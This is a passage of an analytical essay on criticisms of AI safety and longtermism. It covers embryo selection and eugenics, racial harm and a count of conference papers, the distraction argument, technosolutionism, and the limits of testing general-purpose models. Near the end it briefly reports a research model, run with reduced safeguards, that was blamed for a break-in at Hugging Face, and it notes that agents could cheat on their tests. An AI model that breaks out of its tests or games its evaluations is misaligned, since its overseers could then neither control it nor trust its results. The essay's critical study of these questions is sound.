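- The podcaster Sam Harris defended Murray. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Ord and MacAskill later appeared on his programme, and Harris endorsed MacAskill's book.

Alexander's email is direct evidence of what he believed when he wrote it. Using a book's statistics is weaker evidence of sympathy with its racial claims. Appearing on a podcast is evidence of very little, since authors go on podcasts to promote their books.

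The usual reply is that individuals' remarks do not define a field. Torres accepts that some effective altruists and longtermists don't hold these views, but answers that the people who made the remarks are leaders rather than fringe members, which is true of both Bostrom and Alexander. Their statements are a good reason to distrust their judgment about race and heredity, and to check whether the concepts they introduced rest on the same assumptions. The statements are not evidence of what an engineer who tests models for deception believes.

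### Embryo selection as a safety strategy

Some supporters of AI safety do propose raising human intelligence by genetic means, and people in the field have studied the idea since at least 2013. That year, MIRI's *New Paper* announced a study that Carl Shulman had written with Bostrom while Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI. In the study, published in 2014 as *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selecting embryos would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years.

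They expected much larger effects from a procedure that does not yet exist for humans. Bostrom also discussed it in *Superintelligence*, and an Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Iterated embryo selection*, calls it a possible path to superintelligence. Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, an essay by the political scientist Jennifer Denbow, summarises the steps:

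1. Read the genes of a number of embryos and select those that score highest for the desired trait.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Iterated embryo selection would compress several generations of breeding into a few years. According to Torres, Bostrom's paper put the gain from ten rounds at up to 130 IQ points. Denbow calls claims of more than 100 points "unfounded and ludicrous".

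Ordinary embryo selection can do far less, and simple statistics explain why. Suppose parents have *n* embryos and pick the one with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain over an average embryo is

gain = *k* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *k* is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos will be. *How to Make Superbabies* gives gains of about 2 points from two embryos and 6 from ten, which imply that *s* is about 4. A 2019 article in the journal *Cell*, which Mother Jones cites, found an average gain of only 2.5 points from five embryos, which implies that *s* is about 2.15.

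| Embryos | *k* | Gain if *s* = 4 | Gain if *s* = 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 12 points | 7 points |

Better genetic predictors would raise *s*, but extra embryos soon stop helping. Going from 100 embryos to 500 adds about two points at best.

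This is why the most ambitious supporters want to edit genes as well as select them. *How to Make Superbabies*, by the pseudonymous blogger GeneSmith, who runs a gene-editing startup, estimates that 500 edits could raise a child's IQ by about 50 points. Commenters objected that a gene variant associated with high IQ in a survey may not cause it, so editing it might do nothing, and that edits that each help alone might do harm in large numbers. GeneSmith's side had already conceded some mistakes, which one commenter calculated had inflated the editing estimate by about half. The reply was that a better predictor would roughly cancel the error, but nobody had published that predictor.

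The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has made the fullest case for connecting this technology with AI. He worked at MIRI for seven years, decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve alignment, and founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024. His argument, as he sets it out in posts and in a funding appeal on the website Manifund, is roughly this:

1. Alignment is probably far too difficult for the present generation.
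2. Much smarter people would have a better chance of solving it.
3. Genetic technology is the most feasible way to produce much smarter people.
4. Speeding up that technology therefore reduces existential risk, if people can delay AGI for long enough.

The condition in the fourth step is very demanding. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post by a supporter of the idea, noted that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. Even a child conceived now would not turn 20 until 2047, and the technology for large gains is not ready. GeneSmith thinks it more likely than not that AI will have taken over before the first enhanced generation grows up, and calls the children a "backup plan" in case alignment fails or a disaster halts AI. Benson-Tilsen wants a pause and doubts confident predictions that AGI is near. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), he says the chance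 of solving alignment may not be high even with more brainpower.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), another of Benson-Tilsen's essays, considers the worry that smarter people might also make matters worse, because some of them would build AGI. In the discussion of GeneSmith's post, one reader argued that a new, more intelligent kind of human might treat everyone else as people have treated animals. Others feared that only the rich would benefit. These objections came from within the community that critics accuse of taking eugenics for granted, though several of the readers who raised them still wanted the work to go ahead.

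The idea does have funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants for Tallinn, set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for human self-enhancement, "especially intelligence enhancement", so that people could keep pace with AI. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers on that round. The fund expected to give away $20–40 million in all, and also set aside $2–4 million each for climate change and animal welfare. Denbow adds that Tallinn has invested in Conception, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells, and that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $6.5 million to a team that had done this in mice.

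Even so, genetic enhancement is marginal to AI safety. *New cause area*, written by a supporter, complains that searching the Effective Altruism Forum for the usual terms brought up only a handful of results. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* involves human genes. Investors in embryo companies are also a poor proxy for the field. Mother Jones lists Thiel, Altman and Andreessen among them, and Andreessen is one of AI safety's best-known opponents. The charge about practice therefore applies to one of the field's oldest institutes, one of its main donors and some of its present or former researchers, but not to most of its research.

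### Free choice and the ranking of lives

Defenders of genetic enhancement answer the comparison with eugenics by saying that parents would make their own choices. Kian Sadeghi, founder of the embryo-screening company Nucleus, told Mother Jones that there is "no universal ideal", because parents define the best child so differently. If parents wanted different things, their choices would not push the population in any one direction. Nobody would be sterilised by the state, as people were in California.

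Disability scholars and their allies reply that free choices can produce the same ranking of lives. Suppose 1,000 children a year would be born with some disability, and 90 per cent of the parents use screening to avoid it. Only 100 such children are then born, as if a law had prevented the other 900 births. The remaining families may find fewer specialist doctors and less sympathy, because others think they could have avoided the expense. Later parents therefore have more reason to screen, even though nobody forces them to.

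Bostrom objects to state coercion, but Denbow reads him as hoping that social and economic pressure will make genetic selection "the thing responsible enlightened couples do". Some people who sell genetic selection also have views about the population as a whole. Jonathan Anomaly, communications director of the screening company Herasight, worried in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" that successful, well-educated women were having too few children.

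The difference in consent still matters, because forcibly sterilising someone gravely wrongs them and offering a couple a test does not. Parents who choose an embryo without Tay-Sachs may only want to spare a child great suffering, and need not think less of children who have the disease. This defence is weaker for IQ, because a child of average intelligence is not ill. Denbow told Mother Jones that selling higher IQ reinforces the false idea that some people are "more worthwhile". In the discussion of GeneSmith's post, one commenter called people with an IQ of 60 "defective", while agreeing that it would be immoral to kill or forcibly sterilise them. As the disability critique predicts, the commenter rejected coercion but still ranked lives.

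The ethicist Peter Singer, a leading effective altruist, went much further in *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), where he and a co-author argued that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Torres says that no effective altruist or longtermist has complained, which would be very hard to prove. Singer's argument is about newborns and long predates AI safety, so it is evidence about effective altruism's intellectual background rather than about AI research.

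The disability critique applies to AI safety through Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a world of people with ordinary human abilities is a failure if they can never become posthuman. Researchers who fear only extinction or loss of control do not make that judgment, and they share the disability scholars' fear that beings with greater abilities will decide that those with lesser abilities do not count.

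## Race, and whose harm counts as a safety problem

AI safety researchers say they want to protect humanity. Critics who draw on Black studies reply that Western writers have long used "humanity" to mean only some people, and that the field can promise to save humanity while neglecting what AI does to Black people. This charge concerns the harms researchers choose to study rather than their beliefs about heredity, so anyone can test part of it by counting the papers on each harm.

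### Wynter's argument about "Man"

The argument starts from the work of the Jamaican philosopher and novelist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter (2003), in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, argued that the modern West treats its own idea of a person, which she calls "Man", as if it described the whole human species. Man is Western and middle-class, and she calls the substitution "overrepresentation". Her history of it has three stages:

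1. The medieval Church defined people by their faith. The true Christian was the norm, and heretics, infidels and pagans were the contrast.
2. From the Renaissance, European thinkers described Man as the rational subject of a state. Colonisers then put Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans in the infidel's place, as people who lacked reason.
3. In the nineteenth century, Europeans began to describe Man in biological terms, and cast people of Black African descent as humans who had not fully evolved.

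Wynter distinguishes the goal of securing the well-being of Man from that of securing the well-being of the human species. Anyone who confuses the two can pursue the first while believing they serve the second.

Her essay is about colonialism rather than AI. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply it to AI safety in *Whose Safety?*, roughly as follows:

1. A field that sets out to prevent catastrophe has to decide whose losses count as a catastrophe for humanity.
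2. AI safety counts weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control. It treats racism in AI systems as "bias", a lesser problem that belongs to AI ethics.
3. Anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic, since it justified slavery and colonialism and still leads societies to accept Black deaths.
4. The line between catastrophe and bias therefore depends on whose harm is at stake, and the "humanity" that the field protects is Man.

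The third premise is hard to dispute as history, but the conclusion goes further than the premises. Human extinction would kill people of every race, so a researcher who tries to prevent it is not protecting only white people. The narrow definition of safety also leaves out invasions of privacy and misinformation, which harm many white people. This suggests that the definition depends on the kind of harm, including sudden or irreversible disasters but excluding gradual damage.

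Silva and Oduro could answer that such a line still has unequal effects. People who fare well under present systems can think mainly about future disasters. A Black patient has a more immediate problem if a hospital's algorithm fails to refer her for treatment. This version of the argument is easier to defend, and it does not depend on anyone in the field holding racist views.

Silva and Oduro also quote well-known people who rank the two kinds of danger. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would make any other problem stop mattering, so his remark does not help anyone decide how to divide their efforts while extinction is only a possibility. Geoffrey Hinton said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva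 and Oduro leave out the end of his sentence, where he added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström (2024) quotes the full sentence in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

### White machines and white fears

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, similarly found that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images of AI and AI characters in film mostly look or sound white. White actors play the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. In experiments that Cave and Dihal cite, between 53 and 70 per cent of participants gave a robot the race that matched its colouring, and at most 20 per cent said that race did not apply.

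Cave and Dihal think that white designers copying themselves explains at most part of why machines are portrayed as white, because white authors have often made aliens look East Asian or Caribbean. They suggest two more reasons. People in white culture associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so they imagine a machine with those qualities as white. A white robot servant also lets its owners picture a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

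The association with power is most relevant to fears of an AI takeover. Cave and Dihal argue that white audiences cannot imagine being surpassed by machines they picture as Black, so even films modelled on slave revolts depict the rebel machines as white. They worry that such images lead the public and policymakers to focus on the risks to white professionals, although automated decisions are likely to hurt marginalised groups more.

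Cave and Dihal acknowledge that their method is interpretive, and their evidence about online images comes from two Google searches in April 2020. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, replied that whiteness takes many forms in AI and that scholars need to study it together with gender. In a response to their commentators, Cave and Dihal came close to Wynter's point, arguing that people of colour "only get to represent part of humanity", whereas a white character can stand for people in general.

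All this is better evidence about popular culture than about safety research. The language models that researchers now test have no faces.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University, argues that warnings of an AI apocalypse are entangled with what he calls "White Crisis", an anxiety that white dominance is about to end. White writers have repeatedly voiced this anxiety, as Lothrop Stoddard did in *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920). For Ali, "the world" under threat is the world order that European colonisers built. He thinks transhumanism would preserve its hierarchy, in which Europeans ranked themselves as humans above supposed subhumans, because a mostly white group would become transhuman while everyone else stayed merely human. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) extends this work by treating talk of existential risk as political theology, in which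 political ideas keep a religious structure.

Ali claims only that White Crisis is one cause of transhumanism's appeal, but most of his evidence is resemblance, and the timing of public alarm fits events in AI better. Attention to existential risk surged in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two open letters. A researcher could test Ali's explanation by asking the same people about AI and racial change, then checking whether the two fears are correlated after controlling for other differences. His point about hierarchy does not depend on anyone's fears. If enhancement is expensive and its first buyers are mostly rich and white, it will widen an existing gap whatever the buyers intend.

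### Beckstead on saving lives in rich countries

Critics also cite a passage from one of longtermism's early texts. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, considered what a concern for the far future implies about saving lives today:

1. Saving a life has ripple effects, which are its indirect effects on other people and later generations.
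2. Rich countries innovate more, and their workers are more productive.
3. Saving a life in a poor country may therefore have "significantly smaller ripple effects".
4. Other things being equal, it is therefore plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important.

Beckstead said this departs from ordinary humanitarian standards, which treat the two lives as about equally important to save. Torres argues that such reasoning reinforces racial subordination. Most people in the richest countries are white and most people in the poorest are not, so ranking lives by their economic effects will usually favour white people, even though the argument never mentions race.

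*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* argues that longtermists are not committed to giving money to rich people, let alone to taking it from poor countries. One commenter on the response pointed out that Beckstead was making an abstract argument about enormous spans of time. In the commenter's example, the same reasoning applied in the twelfth century might have favoured a life in what is now Turkey, then far ahead in science, over one in war-torn Britain. The commenter did not think Beckstead's argument was right, but the example shows that the argument ranks places by what they contribute at the time, not by a fixed order of races.

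Another commenter noted that saving a life costs far more in a rich country. Malaria nets save one for about $4,000, whereas the US Department of Transportation's standard figure for 2024 justifies spending up to $13.7 million per life. At those prices, a life saved in the United States would need about 3,400 times the ripple effects to be as good value. Average income in the richest countries is very roughly a hundred times that in the poorest, so if ripple effects grow in proportion to income, a donor who accepts Beckstead's argument should still buy the nets.

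This reply justifies donations to poor countries, but only because lives there are cheap to save. If a scarce vaccine cost the same to deliver everywhere, Beckstead's reasoning would favour sending it to rich countries first. He did not claim that rich people's lives are worth more in themselves, but critics object to any ranking of people by their usefulness, especially when colonial rule helped make some countries rich and others poor.

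The passage has less bearing on AI safety. Extinction would kill people however productive they are, so the case for preventing it does not depend on Beckstead's comparison. He later ran the longtermist fund that FTX paid for, so his views on priorities matter. But to show that this view influenced the fund, a critic would have to find grants that it explains.

### Race in 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro tested their argument on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers, nearly all the main-track papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would count against their argument, including a rise in research on race at the conferences where safety research was growing.

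A language model first assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning according to its main focus. A related model then reread the 8,374 safety and ethics papers and kept those in which safety or ethics was at least an equal goal. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020, and share of all accepted papers | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
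| Papers in 2025, and share of all accepted papers | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | None | 77 papers (1.8%) |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Carry out audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, 6 of them just as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for studying the inner workings of image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss control of AGI. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race. The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of them, though they account for only 2.5 per cent of all accepted papers. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published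 30.

Only 3 of the 254 papers describe racial harm in the language of safety in their abstracts, even though some of the papers study tools meant to make AI safer. Those papers found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The problem is clear even without Wynter's theory, because a filter that blocks harmless speech because of the speaker's dialect is working badly, and a safety team that never checks for this will not notice.

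### How far the definition produces the result

Silva and Oduro told the models to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They chose this narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one leading AI companies use, and they accept that the separation of race from safety partly results from the definition.

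Of the three checks that they say do not depend on how the models classed the papers, only the third avoids relying on a model's judgement. The first, how often safety papers mention race, depends on the classification because the models were instructed to class most papers about racial bias as ethics. The second, the vocabulary of the abstracts, is more independent but still relies on a model's judgement of which words belong to safety. The third is where papers on race appear, which depends on what the conferences chose to accept.

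The count would change considerably under a different definition. *Mind the Gap!*, a study of co-authorship across the two fields, also counted work on robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro's model classed as safety only 27 per cent of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had put in that category. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's still broader definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety research, including those that name Black communities. The count therefore measures what the narrow definition leaves out, rather than everything that researchers do to make AI less harmful.

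The labels are fairly reliable. A model from another company agreed almost perfectly with the original model on which abstracts name Black communities. Where the two models disagreed on any of the main labels, one of the authors reviewed the paper and sided with the original label in 73 per cent of cases. All four errors about naming Black communities were papers the original model missed, so the figure of 77 is a minimum. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they may also have missed papers that discuss race only in the main text.

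The 11 per cent figure needs more caution because the models did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore count as mentioning no such harm. The figure measures attention to harm that AI does to particular people or groups, and is weak evidence about whether safety researchers care about people.

Silva and Oduro also did not code race in the papers on reliability or general machine learning, so nobody can tell whether safety researchers neglect race more than other engineers at the same conferences do. Safety papers can be expected to differ somewhat from ethics papers, because few of them discuss social harm of any kind. If the 246 that do had named Black communities as often as comparable ethics papers, about six would have named them, and the rule for classifying bias research could easily explain why those six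 are missing.

### Where the research on catastrophe is

The count also gives little support to the idea that fear of extinction drives the field's published work. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) are mainly about scheming and deception (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), control of models that may be untrustworthy (2) or biological risk (1). Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together account for 72 per cent.

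Silva and Oduro describe these 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, which understates how much there is. They sorted papers by subject, so their count may miss work such as interpretability research done in the hope of catching a model that deceives people. They also left out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on scheming and dangerous capabilities.

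Even with those allowances, these conferences had too little research on extinction for it to have crowded out race. A more ordinary explanation is that engineers prefer problems they can score automatically. That would also explain why so few safety papers use participants, deployed systems or audits. Silva and Oduro found all three to be more common in papers that name Black communities. If so, changing what conferences accept as evidence would do more for research on racial harm than persuading anyone to give up longtermism.

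Company policy is closer to what the critics describe. The leading developers' safety frameworks commit them to act when a model reaches a certain level of danger. According to Silva and Oduro, nearly all the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could systematically disadvantage Black people in housing, hiring or the courts without triggering any of the safeguards.

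They found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples count against any claim that discrimination is too vague for a safety framework. Defenders of the other companies could reply that many countries already ban discrimination, whereas these companies' frameworks deal with dangers the law had not yet addressed. That division of labour is reasonable only if someone enforces the ban on AI systems, which usually requires the kind of audit that safety researchers rarely carry out.

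### The distraction argument

The critics' complaint is more serious if safety researchers also take attention away from people who do study racial harm. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues raise this worry in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* when they ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They think warnings of annihilation make every lesser threat look trivial. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, similarly urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

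*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It argues that rich countries' talk of existential risk attracts investment and ignores actual suffering, and it cites misinformation in Kenya that did damage before today's language models existed. It also finds the usual list of immediate harms inadequate for these countries, so shifting attention from future risks to present ones would not be enough to answer its objection.

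Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet.
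2. If it has these effects, it distracts from harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from harm that AI does today.

They doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominate policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from large models and signed several on deepfakes.

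Swoboda and colleagues include an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Later events have weakened some of their evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed one later that year. Politicians have therefore begun to legislate on the risks that safety researchers emphasise, which supports the first premise. It does not support the second, because California had passed laws on both kinds of harm.

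### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about existential risks, one read about immediate risks such as bias, and one read about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

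The items about existential risk worked as expected. They raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms would fall at the same time, but most of them rose slightly:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in an earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
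| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a few chance results likely. After they adjusted for this, only the first increase, of 0.18, was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce the fall, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Part of the difference may be because the third study asked each participant about every harm, while the earlier one asked about a single harm chosen at random.

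Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They do not measure the effect of years of coverage, and the published averages do not separate concern about racism from concern about other immediate harms.

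### Money, laws and official attention

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates what the experiments show when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects.

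Häggström explains why the effect on institutions could still go either way. If safety and ethics compete for a fixed amount of money and attention, each can gain only at the other's expense. But alarm about AI may increase the total, and some of the increase may reach ethics. He cites preliminary evidence that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during 2023, as concern about extinction spread. He does not treat this as proof, because many other things happened that year, including the rapid adoption of chatbots.

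Silva and Oduro's figures fit the second possibility. Ethics papers fell from 90 per cent of all safety and ethics papers in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2025, but their number almost quadrupled. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety research had not become so popular, but we cannot tell from these figures.

Some competition between work on bias and work on extinction risk is unavoidable. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a developer worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Government bodies also have to choose. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government cited crime and national security as its reasons rather than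 extinction, so longtermists may have had little to do with the change. But an official body can set bias aside like this even when the public is worried about it, and experiments with news headlines would not detect that.

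## The charge of technosolutionism

Critics see the safety field's preference for problems that a computer can score as part of technosolutionism, the wider habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones. They make three separate complaints about people who build AGI or try to make it safe:

- They present AGI as the answer to poverty, disease and climate change, which persist largely for political reasons.
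- They treat the danger of AI as an engineering problem, alignment, so nobody asks who is building AI and why.
- They assume that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, which leaves only the question of how to build it safely.

The last complaint clearly does not apply to someone who campaigns for a permanent ban on AGI, though all three may apply to a company that promises "safe AGI".

### What Morozov meant by the word

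The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the idea of technosolutionism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it means a preference for grand, narrow answers to complicated problems. Morozov's solutionist treats a messy social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer, without first finding out what the problem is.

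Solutionism is more than optimism that a tool will work. Morozov accepts that solutionists' tools often do work, but objects that solutionists have by then replaced the original problem with a different one. For example, online courses in which students grade one another may teach facts cheaply, but he thinks education means learning to think critically. He cites the president of Williams College, who said that the best predictor of students' intellectual success there was how much personal contact they had with professors. Administrators short of money will still tend to choose the cheaper version, and more demanding reforms then lose support. Morozov also thinks that some of what solutionists want to remove, such as ambiguity in politics, is often useful.

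He does not recommend inaction, and he agrees that climate change is urgent. To establish that someone is a solutionist, a critic therefore has to show that the person has misdescribed a problem, not just that they want to use technology. A vaccine, for example, is a technical answer to a virus but is not solutionist.

### AGI as the answer to everything

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who defended the energy use of data centres roughly as follows:

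1. People are not set up to cooperate well enough to solve climate change.
2. In the long run, AGI has the best chance of solving it.
3. We should therefore build data centres faster, despite their cost to the climate.

AI Now objects that this leaves out political will, international agreements and money to rehouse people who lose their homes. It adds that earlier technosolutionists at least had to explain how their technology would solve the problem, whereas promoters of AGI say only that it will change everything.

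Schmidt's argument also has a gap, because people who cannot cooperate to cut emissions may not cooperate to carry out an AGI's plan either. His argument works only if the AGI finds something that would spread without much cooperation, such as energy far cheaper than coal, or has enough power to impose its plan. Energy researchers can assess how likely such cheap energy is. An AI that imposed climate policy would be governing, and Altman and Amodei both say they oppose AI doing that.

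Masayoshi Son of SoftBank made an even broader promise at the White House in January 2025, when he told President Trump that superintelligence would solve problems people had never thought they could solve. For *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) asked three AI researchers about this promise. One of them, Eryk Salvaggio, made much the same complaint about politics that Morozov makes about education: democracy consists of people arguing over what to do, so a machine that "solved" their disagreements would end it.

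The charge of technosolutionism fits some problems better than others. Children still die for lack of cheap malaria nets, so a lack of intelligence is not the obstacle there. But nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, and more knowledge would help. Some of the scholars AI Now cited in 2025 argued that AI could only remix what people had already created. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes its promise in medicine more credible. Success with theorems, which have definite answers that a computer can check, is weaker evidence that AI could resolve a dispute over who should pay for sea walls.

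Computer scientists made promises of this kind before AGI was popular. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026) uses "sidepromising" to mean developing harmful technology while pointing to hypothetical benefits. Robotics researchers often cite search and rescue, although the same robots can be used to find targets. An AI company could similarly use promised cures to excuse its present conduct, particularly if it spends little on medicine.

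Such promises come mostly from people who build or finance AI. Safety researchers also make them when, like Tallinn, they expect a well-aligned superintelligence to make other risks manageable, but not when they only warn that AI could kill everyone.

### Alignment as an engineering problem

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large indexes of scholarly publications and found 188 separate items. They kept the 81 that were mainly about the subject, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

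Almost none of the papers discussed what a dangerous AI system would depend on, such as chips, investment, server farms and international politics. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. In one of the few exceptions, Leggett argued that the corporate market, whose single goal is a return on capital, is a machine that people have already built and that manipulates them better than any person could.

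Bareis and colleagues also distrust the papers' use of numbers. One paper suggested that AI agents based on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Another proposed 5 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. Such figures look impartial, and Bareis and colleagues argue that they turn authors into "experts" and imply that somebody must act. The criticism also applies to Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about what AI safety spending would achieve. But a government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and its budget then reflects an unstated estimate that nobody can inspect.

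The review is better evidence about journal articles than about the field as a whole. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the indexes they searched leave out some scientific views, and their review, like Silva and Oduro's count, misses preprints and company reports. They also searched for phrases such as "existential risk", so they could have missed papers on chip exports or company law that do not use them. The review reports most of its findings without counts, in phrases such as "almost no contribution". Its account of politics is also doubtful, because it says that ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into US policymaking, although Andreessen opposes AI safety.

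Even so, the papers leave out an important question about power. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on a research model that it was running with reduced safeguards. Engineers can try to train models not to break out of tests, but no training method will settle who may decide to run a model with reduced safeguards, or who can overrule them. Changing who owns the laboratories would not remove the technical problem, because an agent in a publicly owned laboratory could cheat on its tests too. Treating alignment as an engineering problem is a mistake only if one thinks solving it would be enough.

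### Testing a system that is meant for everything

Gebru and Torres's best argument against AGI does not depend on the history of eugenics. Their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, contrasts AI systems that have specific applications with "undefined systems". With details from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the argument runs:

1. To test whether a product is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it.
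2. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has neither a defined task nor standard operating conditions.
3. Nobody can therefore design tests to determine what people should and should not use it for.
4. So nobody can show that it is safe.
5. Builders should make well-scoped systems instead, with a defined purpose and defined limits.

The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* reports that Gebru, speaking at Stanford, objected that technology companies build as if one model could do everything. Safety certification raises a similar problem. An engineer can certify a lift for eight people because she knows that it will carry people up and down a shaft, but she could not certify "a machine for moving things" without knowing its specific use.

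Simple statistics show why the second step matters. Suppose a model handles all *n* test requests safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is about one failure in 3,300 requests, so a model that received a billion requests a day could still fail 300,000 times a day.

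More tests would lower the limit, but the calculation is valid only if the test requests are a random sample of what people will ask. Testers can collect such a sample for a program that transcribes doctors' dictation, but nobody knows what a representative sample would contain for a general-purpose system.

Evaluators partly avoid this problem by starting from a harm instead of a use. They ask whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon or break into a computer network, then give it tasks that would reveal the ability. The third step is too strong, because defined tests can reveal a good deal about a system that has no defined purpose. The fourth step is easier to defend, since evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

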